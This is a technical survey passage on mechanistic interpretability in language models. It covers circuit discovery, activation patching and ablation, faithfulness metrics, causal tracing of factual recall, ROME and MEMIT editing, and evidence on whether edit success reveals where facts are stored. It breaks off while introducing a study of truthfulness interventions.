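# Sparse subgraphs behind language model behaviours: the case studies and how far they generalise

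## What a sparse subgraph is and how it is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network by breaking down its computation. One of its main objects of study is the circuit, a small part of a network that researchers credit with one specific behaviour, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" or repeating a phrase from earlier in the prompt. Researchers usually represent a language model as a network of parts and connections, and claim that the behaviour survives when they disable all but a small fraction of the connections. They have reported this for a range of behaviours. It is harder to establish whether another part of the network could also produce the behaviour, and whether the part they found does anything else.

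The idea comes from work on image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and made three claims that they called speculative: networks contain meaningful features, which are directions in the space of a layer's activations; weights connect these features into circuits; and similar features and circuits form in different models. Their example circuits were small enough to understand by reading the weights. For instance, a neuron that detects a curve has positive weights from simpler curve detectors along that curve and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. They said they had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim.

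In that work an edge could only join neighbouring layers, which doesn't suit a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied toy transformers with at most two layers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and introduced the picture that the field still uses. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, applied it to GPT-2 small, a small but real language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They used a circuit of 26 attention heads to explain how the model picks the right name to finish a sentence.

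### From a transformer to a graph

A language model of this kind predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token in the prompt. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. The stream then passes through a stack of blocks with the same structure, each containing a layer of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Every head and every MLP reads from the stream and adds its output back. After the last block, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, which are raw scores for each token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities.

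Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. At the current position, a head computes a query, and at every position up to and including that one, it computes a key and a value. The match between the query and each key determines how much of that position's value the head takes. A head therefore has three separate inputs from the residual stream, one each for the queries, keys and values. An MLP block works on one position at a time, passing the stream through a wide hidden layer whose coordinates are the neurons.

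Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, the input to any component is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. Each term in that sum can be treated as a separate connection, or edge. For example, a head in block 2 has a direct edge to the MLP block in block 10, even though the code never computes that term separately. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, define the computational graph this way, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and each node's input as the sum of the outputs of all nodes with an edge to it. A circuit is then a subgraph that connects the model's inputs to its logits.

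GPT-2 small has 12 blocks, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) gives the rule for counting its 32,491 edges. With the blocks numbered from 0 to 11, each head in block *b* has three inputs, and each input can draw on 1 + 13*b* sources (the embedding, plus 13 components for each earlier block). The MLP draws on the same sources plus the 12 heads of its own block. The output draws on all 157 sources.

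| Edges ending at | Sum over blocks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 36 × (1 + 13*b*) | 31,320 |
| MLP blocks | 13 + 13*b* | 1,014 |
| Output | | 157 |
| Total | | 32,491 |

About 96% of the edges end at attention heads, largely because each head's queries, keys and values are counted as separate inputs. If each head's inputs were counted as one, the total would be 11,611 edges. The number of edges in "one per cent of the edges" therefore depends on how inputs are counted.

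In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) ran a search algorithm on a task where GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. The algorithm kept 68 edges, about 0.2% of the total. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges that recover at least 85% of the model's performance. The nodes can be whole heads and MLP blocks, single neurons or learned features, and some graphs have a separate node for each token position. The same behaviour can look quite different depending on which kind of node is used.

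### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

The basic experiment needs two prompts that differ in one respect. For example, the clean prompt can be "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in", a pair used in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023). The usual measure is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one.

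Activation patching copies one component's activation from one run into the other. To repair a corrupted run, a researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt, saves the output of, say, one MLP block, and pastes it into the same place in a run on the Colosseum prompt. If the logit difference rises from −2 to 1, the patch has restored 3 of the 6 points that separate the two runs, or 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 the clean one. To damage a clean run, the researcher pastes the Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run and measures how far the difference falls. Repeating either procedure for every component shows which ones the behaviour seems to depend on.

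Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use a toy circuit to show why these two directions are not symmetric. In the circuit, components A and B feed a third component, C.

- If C needs both A and B, damaging either one breaks the behaviour, but repairing either one alone does nothing, since the other is still corrupted.
- If C needs only one of them, repairing either one restores the behaviour, but damaging either one alone does nothing, since the other still works.

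A researcher who patches one component at a time, in only one direction, will miss A and B in one of these two cases. Both cases occur in real transformers, where a later head may depend on an earlier one and some heads act as backups when another head fails.

The choice of prompts matters just as much, because patching only finds parts that deal with the difference between them. Heimersheim and Nanda give a neat set of examples. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre traces the landmark. Swapping the English prompt for an Italian one traces the language, and may leave the machinery for recalling the fact untouched. Swapping "in the city of" for "in the country of" traces which attribute the model retrieves. Anything the two prompts share stays invisible, so a component that does essential work for both landmarks, such as signalling that a place name should come next, won't show up at all.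 (Causal tracing, an early variant from research on factual recall, adds random noise to the subject's embedding instead of using a second prompt.)

The logit difference is a useful measure here because it is close to a linear function of the residual stream, so each component adds or subtracts a roughly fixed amount. Probabilities don't have this property. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit might raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference is also unaffected by components that raise both answers' logits equally. However, it can be misleading when a patch simply breaks the model, because this lowers the wrong answer's logit on the corrupted prompt and so raises the difference as if the patch had restored the behaviour.

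### Disabling everything else

Patching one component at a time suggests candidates for the circuit. To test a whole circuit, researchers keep the candidate edges and ablate all the others (remove their contribution). There are three common ways to ablate an edge.

- **Zero ablation** replaces an activation with zeros. It's simple, but zero has no special meaning inside a transformer, and the model may break because its activations now look like nothing it produces in normal use.
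- **Mean ablation** replaces the activation with its average over some set of prompts.
- **Resample ablation** replaces it with its value on another input, usually the corrupted prompt. This is activation patching in the damaging direction, applied to many parts at once.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that the last two delete only the information that varies across the prompts. Whatever stays constant, such as general grammar or the fact that the answer is a name, remains in the "disabled" part of the model. Researchers do this deliberately to isolate a narrow task. But a circuit that passes the test is never running on its own, because the rest of the model still supplies everything the prompts have in common.

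It also matters whether the ablation acts on nodes or on edges. If a researcher replaces a head's whole output, every later component receives the replacement. Replacing one edge changes what a single later component receives. In the edge version that Hanna and colleagues use, the input to a node *v* is

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \left[\, i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u \,\right]$$

where $i_e$ is 1 for an edge inside the circuit and 0 otherwise, $z_u$ is the output of the earlier node *u* in the current run, and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. With every edge in the circuit, this is the ordinary model on the clean prompt. With none, it is the ordinary model on the corrupted one.

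The standard score for the result is faithfulness. In the form that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, adopt for their benchmark of interpretability methods, it is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is the measure of behaviour, usually the logit difference averaged over many prompts. *C* is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, *G* is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Keep the invented numbers from before: the full model scores 4, and the model with every edge corrupted scores −2. If the circuit scores 2.8, then

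$$f(C) = \frac{2.8 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = \frac{4.8}{6} = 0.8$$

The circuit recovers 80% of the gap between a fully ablated model and an intact one. Wang and colleagues used a simpler ratio, the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, which would give 2.8 / 4, or 70%, for the same experiment. Two papers could therefore report different percentages without disagreeing about anything inside the model, and other disputes about scoring go much further.

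Faithfulness scores often don't behave like shares between 0 and 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70m, a very small language model. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out heads that work against the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can look like a full recovery, with a score near 1, because the effects of the two omissions can cancel out.

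A faithfulness score also has to come with the circuit's size, because the whole model is a perfectly faithful circuit of itself but useless as an explanation. Heimersheim and Nanda consider recovering 80% of the performance with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. That seems right, though nobody has a principled way to trade faithfulness against size.

### Five claims that travel together

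"A small subgraph drives this behaviour" can mean at least five things, and each needs its own experiment.

| Claim | What it asserts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The circuit alone reproduces the behaviour | Ablate everything outside it and compute faithfulness |
| Necessity | Removing the circuit damages the behaviour more than removing a comparable random set | Ablate the circuit, then random sets of the same size and make-up |
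| Specificity | Removing the circuit damages its own task more than other tasks | Ablate it and measure several tasks |
| Uniqueness | No clearly different subgraph explains the behaviour equally well | Repeat the search with other settings or samples and compare what comes out |
| Transfer | The circuit still explains the behaviour on other inputs | Find it on one set of prompts and score it on another |

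Not every paper uses the random set in the second row. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) calls a circuit necessary if ablating it removes the behaviour. But ablating any large part of a network does harm, so Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, subtract the damage from ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. If the model gets 90% of answers right when intact, 80% after the random ablation and 35% after the circuit is ablated, their necessity score is (80 − 35) / 90 = 0.5. Without the control, the score would also include the 10 points lost to any ablation of that size.

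A circuit may reproduce a behaviour by itself without being necessary for it. For example, backup heads may let the model perform quite well when the circuit is removed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) therefore measures faithfulness twice. It should be near 1 when everything outside the circuit is removed, and near 0 when the circuit itself is removed. Circuits often do poorly on strict versions of such tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied three idealised tests to six circuits. The synthetic circuits, which were known in advance, did well. Of the circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models, one passed two tests, another passed one, and the rest passed none.

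A component can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. If every task relies on some MLP block, removing it will hurt whichever task a researcher is studying, and the block will look like part of that task's mechanism. Li and Subramani found this pattern across six tasks and several models. With one of their two discovery methods, ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did, even though most of the circuits passed the necessity test.

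A search usually returns one subgraph, and papers then call it "the" circuit, so it is easy to assume by accident that it is unique. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on a simple copying task and found circuits with different edges that did the same job. Any of them could have been published with a good faithfulness score. A high score shows that a subgraph is enough to do the job, but doesn't show how many others would be.

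Transfer to other prompts is perhaps what readers are most likely to assume about a circuit without being told. Patching results hold for the prompts in the experiment, and a circuit found on sentences with two people may or may not cover sentences with three. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests this directly by scoring name-completion circuits for GPT-2 on variants of the task. In one set of results, a circuit found on two-person sentences scored −0.62 on three-person ones, which is worse than ablating the entire model. But it had scored only 0.07 on the two-person sentences it came from, so it was barely sufficient even there, and the result doesn't really show a good circuit failing to transfer.

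## Factual recall: tracing a fact and rewriting it

Factual recall is one of the best-known behaviours that researchers have attributed to a small part of a language model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They treated a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as the Space Needle, "is in the city of" and Seattle. The prompt gives the subject and relation, and the model must supply the object. The researchers first looked for the activations that carry the fact, then changed the weights there to see whether the model's answer would change.

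### Causal tracing

The search, called causal tracing, runs the model in three ways on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researchers save its hidden states, meaning the contents of the residual stream at each token after each layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings themselves. The model loses much of the information about which landmark the prompt names, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
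3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with its value from the clean run. Everything after that point runs as usual.

They repeat the third run for every token and layer. Two differences in the probability of the right object *o* summarise the results:

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

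The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct object, and the indirect effect is how much restoring one state raises it again. Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly, this probability averaged 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points.

Two places stood out. One was the last token of the prompt in the last layers, which is no surprise, because the model reads its prediction from there. The other was the last token of the subject's name, in the middle layers. Restoring the single state at layer 15 there recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect. (An appendix to the paper puts the probability after this restoration at 15.0%, which would be a recovery of only about 6.5 points.)

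The researchers then restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. Restoring a single layer's output did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more. The evidence for MLPs therefore applies to a stretch of about ten blocks rather than to any single block.

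Another experiment tested whether the MLPs themselves play a causal role in recalling the fact. A restored state at a low layer can affect the answer through the later MLPs at the same token or by other routes. The researchers blocked the route through the MLPs by freezing their outputs at their corrupted values, then restored states as before. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention layers' outputs instead produced no such change. This is consistent with the early state identifying the subject and the middle MLPs turning that identity into facts about it.

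Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle-layer MLP takes an encoding of the subject as input and adds some stored properties of that subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the accumulated result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle-layer MLPs could store any fact equally well.

Some individual cases differ from the average. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric" it was "Mitsubishi". In some cases where the model had little confidence in its answer, no token in the subject's name stood out.

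### Rewriting one fact

If a middle-layer MLP stores facts about a subject, it should be possible to replace one of them by editing that MLP. Meng and colleagues built a method for this, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), and applied it to layer 18 of GPT-2 XL.

An MLP block gets its output by multiplying the vector of its neuron activations by a weight matrix, *W*. ROME treats *W* as a memory. The activation vector is a key *k* that identifies the subject, and the output *Wk* is the value stored under that key. (These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention heads.) Suppose we want the model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris.

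**Choosing the key.** The researchers run the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle", record the neuron activations at the last subject token, and average them to get $k_*$. Averaging makes the edit depend less on the text before the name. Leaving out the random texts lowered their overall editing score from 89.2 to 86.1.

**Choosing the value.** Next they keep all the weights fixed and use gradient descent to adjust the MLP's output at that token, looking for a vector $v_*$ that makes the model likely to answer "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

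**Writing the pair into the weights.** The new matrix $\hat W$ has to return $v_*$ for $k_*$ while disturbing the old memories as little as possible. Let the columns of *K* be the old keys and those of *V* their values. If training has made *W* the least-squares solution for these pairs, then

$$W K K^\top = V K^\top$$

The new matrix should minimise the same squared error subject to the constraint $\hat W k_* = v_*$. Adding a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives

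$$\hat W K K^\top = V K^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtract the first equation from the second and write *C* for $KK^\top$. Since *C* is symmetric, this leaves

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ and using the constraint then determines Λ:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The change to *W* is a column vector times a row vector. This product is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name. The old keys are unknown, but the formula needs only *C*, which the researchers estimated, up to scale, from 100,000 vectors of neuron activations recorded while the model processed Wikipedia text.

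A two-dimensional case shows what the formula does. Let *W* and *C* both be the identity matrix, so that each key is its own value. The edit should give the key (1, 0) the new value (0, 1). The old value was (1, 0), so the numerator of Λ is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The denominator is 1. The result is

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

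The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1), as intended, and the second key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1). But the key (1, 1), which overlaps with the edited one, used to return (1, 1) and now returns (0, 2). In general, the edit changes the value of any other key *k* by Λ times $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$, so the other subjects most likely to be affected are those whose keys resemble the edited one.

### How well the edits work

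The researchers tested ROME on two datasets. The first, zsRE, consists of questions with factual answers. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer as its top prediction 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the unedited model. On paraphrased questions, ROME did somewhat worse than two editors trained on zsRE, which scored 90.0% and 99.3%. Accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at 24.2%, but this is a weak test because it uses random facts that edits are unlikely to affect.

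They therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with harder checks. For example, after an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in another city, one check is whether the model still places the Louvre in Paris. In the table below, efficacy is the share of edits after which the model assigns the new object a higher probability than the true one. The paraphrase score is the same measure on reworded prompts. Specificity is the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the true object still has the higher probability.

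| GPT-2 XL on CounterFact | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned the new fact but also applied it to neighbouring subjects. Limiting the weight changes prevented this, but the edit then didn't carry over to other wordings. ROME largely avoided both problems. After it changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described Curie as a physician in several contexts and did not change the field it gave for another physicist, Robert Millikan. Fifteen volunteers found the ROME-edited model's text more consistent with the new fact than text from the model with limited fine-tuning, though somewhat less fluent.

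However, each edit changes a fact in only one direction. Editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so correcting the fact fully takes two edits.

The researchers tried ROME at different tokens and layers and found that it worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, which they took as confirmation of the tracing results. Later experiments found that a layer's tracing effect doesn't predict how well editing that layer will work, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the tracing results than it seems.

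### From one edit to thousands

ROME writes one fact at a time into one layer, and repeated edits soon interfere with each other. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which writes a batch of facts across several layers. They worked mainly with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model in which tracing pointed to the MLPs in layers 3 to 8.

MEMIT drops the requirement that each new key return exactly its new value. It minimises the total squared error over old and new memories together. With the new keys as columns of $K_1$ and the gaps between their desired and current values as columns of *R*, the change to the weights is

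$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

In the two-dimensional example, this formula would move the value of (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5), because the old and new memories carry equal weight. In practice, a multiplier on *C* sets the weight of the old memories.

To spread the edit over several layers, the method first finds the hidden state at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then edits layers 3 to 8 in order. The edit to layer 3 is meant to close a sixth of the gap to that state, the edit to layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until the edit to layer 8, which is meant to close the rest. The method measures the gap again after each edit because changing one layer alters the input to the next.

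When the researchers applied ROME's edits sequentially, it did well on CounterFact for up to 10 edits but had begun to degrade by 32. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, its efficacy, paraphrase and specificity scores were all about 50%. MEMIT scored 98.9% for efficacy, 88.6% for paraphrase and 73.7% for specificity, compared with 83.5% specificity for the unedited model. MEMIT also worked on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. For small numbers of edits, ROME generalised better to paraphrases, and Meng and colleagues attributed this to ROME's exact constraint.

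These scores cover only facts. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) also measured how editing affects other abilities. Before editing, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 7B, an open model from 2024, solved 77.3% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark. After 2,000 MEMIT edits in one batch it solved about 35%, and after 5,000 it solved 0.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, fell much less, from 59.2% to 52.7% after 2,000 edits.

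Kwon and colleagues traced much of the damage to the matrix *C*. Estimating it from Wikipedia protects the directions used for encyclopedic text but not those used for maths and code. When they estimated it from text the model had generated, GSM8K accuracy was 48% after 2,000 edits but still fell to 3% after 5,000. So the MLPs that tracing identifies as important for facts also matter for arithmetic, which testing on neighbouring facts can't show.

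AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT, allows changes only in directions that the sampled old keys don't use. In theory, this leaves the old memories untouched. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed that it stays stable for up to 3,000 successive edits, but found that performance degraded after about 5,000. Its advantage was also inconsistent across newer model families.

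### How the fact reaches the answer

Because causal tracing corrupts only the subject, it reveals little about how the model uses the relation. Later work filled in more of the pathway. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) describes three steps:

1. **Subject enrichment.** At the last subject token, the early and middle layers build up a representation that contains many attributes of the subject.
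2. **Relation signal.** Information about the relation moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. **Extraction.** Attention in later layers takes the matching attribute from the subject's representation and adds it at the last token.

The third step selects an attribute from among many in the subject's representation. When the right attribute was the top-ranked word in an attention layer's output, it ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation. This step also depends on enrichment, since swapping in subject representations from earlier layers cut the rate of successful extraction by up to 50%.

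*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that the selection works largely by addition. Three of the four mechanisms it describes are kinds of attention head. Subject heads retrieve attributes of the subject, even when those attributes don't answer the prompt. Relation heads promote answers of the right type, and mixed heads do both.

Suppose that, for the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", subject heads add 2 to the logits of "basketball" and "Chicago", and relation heads add 2 to those of "basketball" and "tennis" (the numbers are invented). "Basketball" wins with 4, although neither group of heads could have picked it out alone. If recall works this way, no single component stores the answer.

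MLPs may also act at the end of the pathway. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) studies models from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 7B and describes attention heads that pass the subject on like the argument of a function. A later MLP applies the function, for example by turning a country into its capital, though some heads do part of this conversion. This account gives later MLPs a larger role than the original hypothesis did, but each may be right for different facts.

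### Tracing on newer models

Kwon and colleagues ran causal tracing on three newer models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They divided each indirect effect by the total effect, so 1 means full recovery. The table gives the strongest layer at the last subject token.

| Model | Layers | Base: peak layer (effect) | Instruction-tuned: peak layer (effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4 (0.283) | 4 (0.338) |
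| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 11 (0.340) | 12 (0.308) |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 8 (0.831) | 14 (1.115) |

Llama, OLMo and Qwen3 all show an effect at the last subject token, but its depth and strength vary a lot. Instruction tuning barely moved the peak in Llama and OLMo, but moved it six layers in Qwen3.

Kwon and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they read the Qwen3 result as a sign of highly localised storage. In the instruction-tuned version, each of the ten layers from 8 to 17 recovered about 70% or more of the loss, so the effect is large but spread across many layers. A value above 1 also means that the restored run did better than the clean one on average. Only 41 of the 100 prompts were usable. A prompt counted if the noise lowered the right answer's probability by just over one percentage point, and dividing by a drop that small can inflate an average.

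Results for the older Qwen2.5 family conflict. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced 100 facts per model. It found the usual early MLP site in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, but in Qwen2.5 1.5B the largest effects came from attention in the earliest layers. Yet when the researchers severed those attention layers, the effect hardly fell. They concluded that severing had not properly suppressed the layers, and switched to zeroing the outputs of five layers at a time, which again pointed to attention.

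Early attention may be gathering the tokens of a name rather than storing facts. Meng and colleagues had already seen a milder version of this pattern in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. They suggested, as one explanation, that these models have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL and so must gather a name's tokens within a layer or two.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that in the larger Qwen2.5 7B, MLPs were still the main site and early attention came second. They mainly studied masked diffusion models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, with each position able to draw on text to its left and right. They compared two of these, LLaDA and Dream, with ordinary models of similar size, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Dream was initialised from Qwen2.5's weights.

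In the diffusion models, the peak was at the same site, the early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token, but it was weaker and more spread out. Tracing effects tend to be larger for facts to which a model assigns higher probability, so Park and Jo compared facts to which both models in a pair gave similar probabilities. The gap narrowed at high probabilities but never closed. For facts with a clean probability above 90%, the peak recovery was 49% in LLaDA against 86% in Llama, and 67% in Dream against 93% in Qwen.

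Editing the same site didn't work equally well in both models. When the new answer was one token long, MEMIT succeeded 92% of the time on LLaDA and 98% on Llama. With four-token answers, the rates were 27% and 89%. Much of this gap arose because the researchers had optimised the edit with every answer position blank, whereas LLaDA generates a long answer through partly filled states. Including such states in the optimisation raised LLaDA's success rate on four-token answers to 73%.

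Some knowledge seems to have no stable location in the model. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applied causal tracing to prompts that ask directly for the current date and found no layer or token position that mattered consistently across wordings.

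## Whether a successful edit shows where a fact is stored

ROME edits an MLP layer in the region that causal tracing identifies, and the model then gives the new answer. This could be taken as evidence that the layer had been storing the old one. Meng and colleagues reasoned roughly this way when they took successful edits in the middle layers as confirmation of their tracing results. Many other papers also check a claimed location by changing something there and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

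A successful edit at a layer is weaker evidence that the layer stores the fact if edits also often succeed at layers that don't store it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an edit succeeds 99% of the time at a layer that stores the fact and 30% of the time at a layer that doesn't. If the layer had a 50% chance of storing the fact before the edit, a success raises that chance to 77%. But if edits at the wrong layer succeed 96% of the time, a success raises it only to 51%.

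### Editing layers that tracing doesn't point to

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They took 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, already completed correctly, such as the Autonomous University of Madrid being in Spain. For each fact they ran causal tracing on the MLP layers, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. They then used ROME to write in a false answer, such as Sweden, at each of nine layers spread from the first to the last. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score:

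$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}}(o_{\text{false}}) - P_{\text{original}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - P_{\text{original}}(o_{\text{false}})}$$

The score is the increase the edit produces in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest increase possible. If the edit raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.49 / 0.98 = 0.5.

If edits work by overwriting a stored fact, they should work better at layers where that fact has a strong tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked in layers such as 1–3 or 16–20, well outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit.

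Hase and colleagues also used regression to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Using both explained 94.8%, so tracing added only 0.1 percentage points.

Most of the variance behind the 94.7% figure probably comes from edits failing at the last layer, since ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every other layer tested. That leaves little for tracing to explain. But near-universal success is itself a serious problem for the inference from editing to storage, because an edit that works almost anywhere is very weak evidence of where the fact was. Tracing also explained little on GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, with other measures of editing success, and when it zeroed activations instead of adding noise.

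A mismatch also appears when models are taught new facts. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained small add-on weights in the early, middle or late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. For facts, late layers worked best and early layers did poorly, although Kwon and colleagues' tracing had peaked at layer 4 of 32 in the same model. However, learning a new fact may not use the same layers as recalling an old one.

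### Why the edits work anyway

ROME and causal tracing differ in several ways. Tracing adds noise to the subject and tries to recover the true answer, while ROME uses a normal prompt and installs a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing problems, to see whether the two would agree when the tasks were more alike:

- **Tracing Reversal** trains the model to give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy.
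- **Fact Erasure** lowers the probability of the true answer.
- **Fact Amplification** raises the probability of the true answer.
- **Fact Forcing** adds noise to the subject, as tracing does, and edits the weights so that the model gives the true answer anyway.

They ran each experiment with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of one or five layers. Fact Forcing with fine-tuning showed the clearest link between the tracing effect and edit success. Layer and tracing effect together explained about 3 percentage points more of the variance in edit success than layer alone, compared with at most about 1.5 in the other experiments. The noisy input seems to be responsible, since changing the target answer or switching between raising and lowering its probability made little difference. Even with Fact Forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the tracing result to choose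 one.

Knowing where a fact is stored doesn't seem to help with erasing it either. This is perhaps more surprising than the result for ROME, because replacing a fact might work by adding a stronger signal somewhere else, while erasing one seems to require finding it.

Their explanation is that a transformer builds up information gradually across its layers, so a strong edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. They summarise the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also point out a difficulty with it, which is that swapping a transformer's layers usually damages the model badly, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream.

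An example from Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), who built the exploration tool *KnowledgeDebugger*, fits this explanation. They read off the tokens that GPT-2 XL's residual stream favoured after each of its 48 layers. For "Elon Musk was born in", the first hint of South Africa appeared at layer 39, and "South" became the top token at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. Editing layer 7, which tracing would have suggested, gave similar results. If the edit had replaced one stored birthplace with another, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. This is only one fact, but it suggests that an edited fact can reach the output in a different way from one the model learned in training.

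### Random places that work as well

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show how comparing the chosen place with random ones can fail to support the inference from a successful edit to a storage location. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, using an existing method, Inference-Time Intervention. The method trains a simple classifier on each head's output to distinguish truthful answers from untruthful ones, picks the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers, and adds a fixed vector to each one's output to make the model more truthful.

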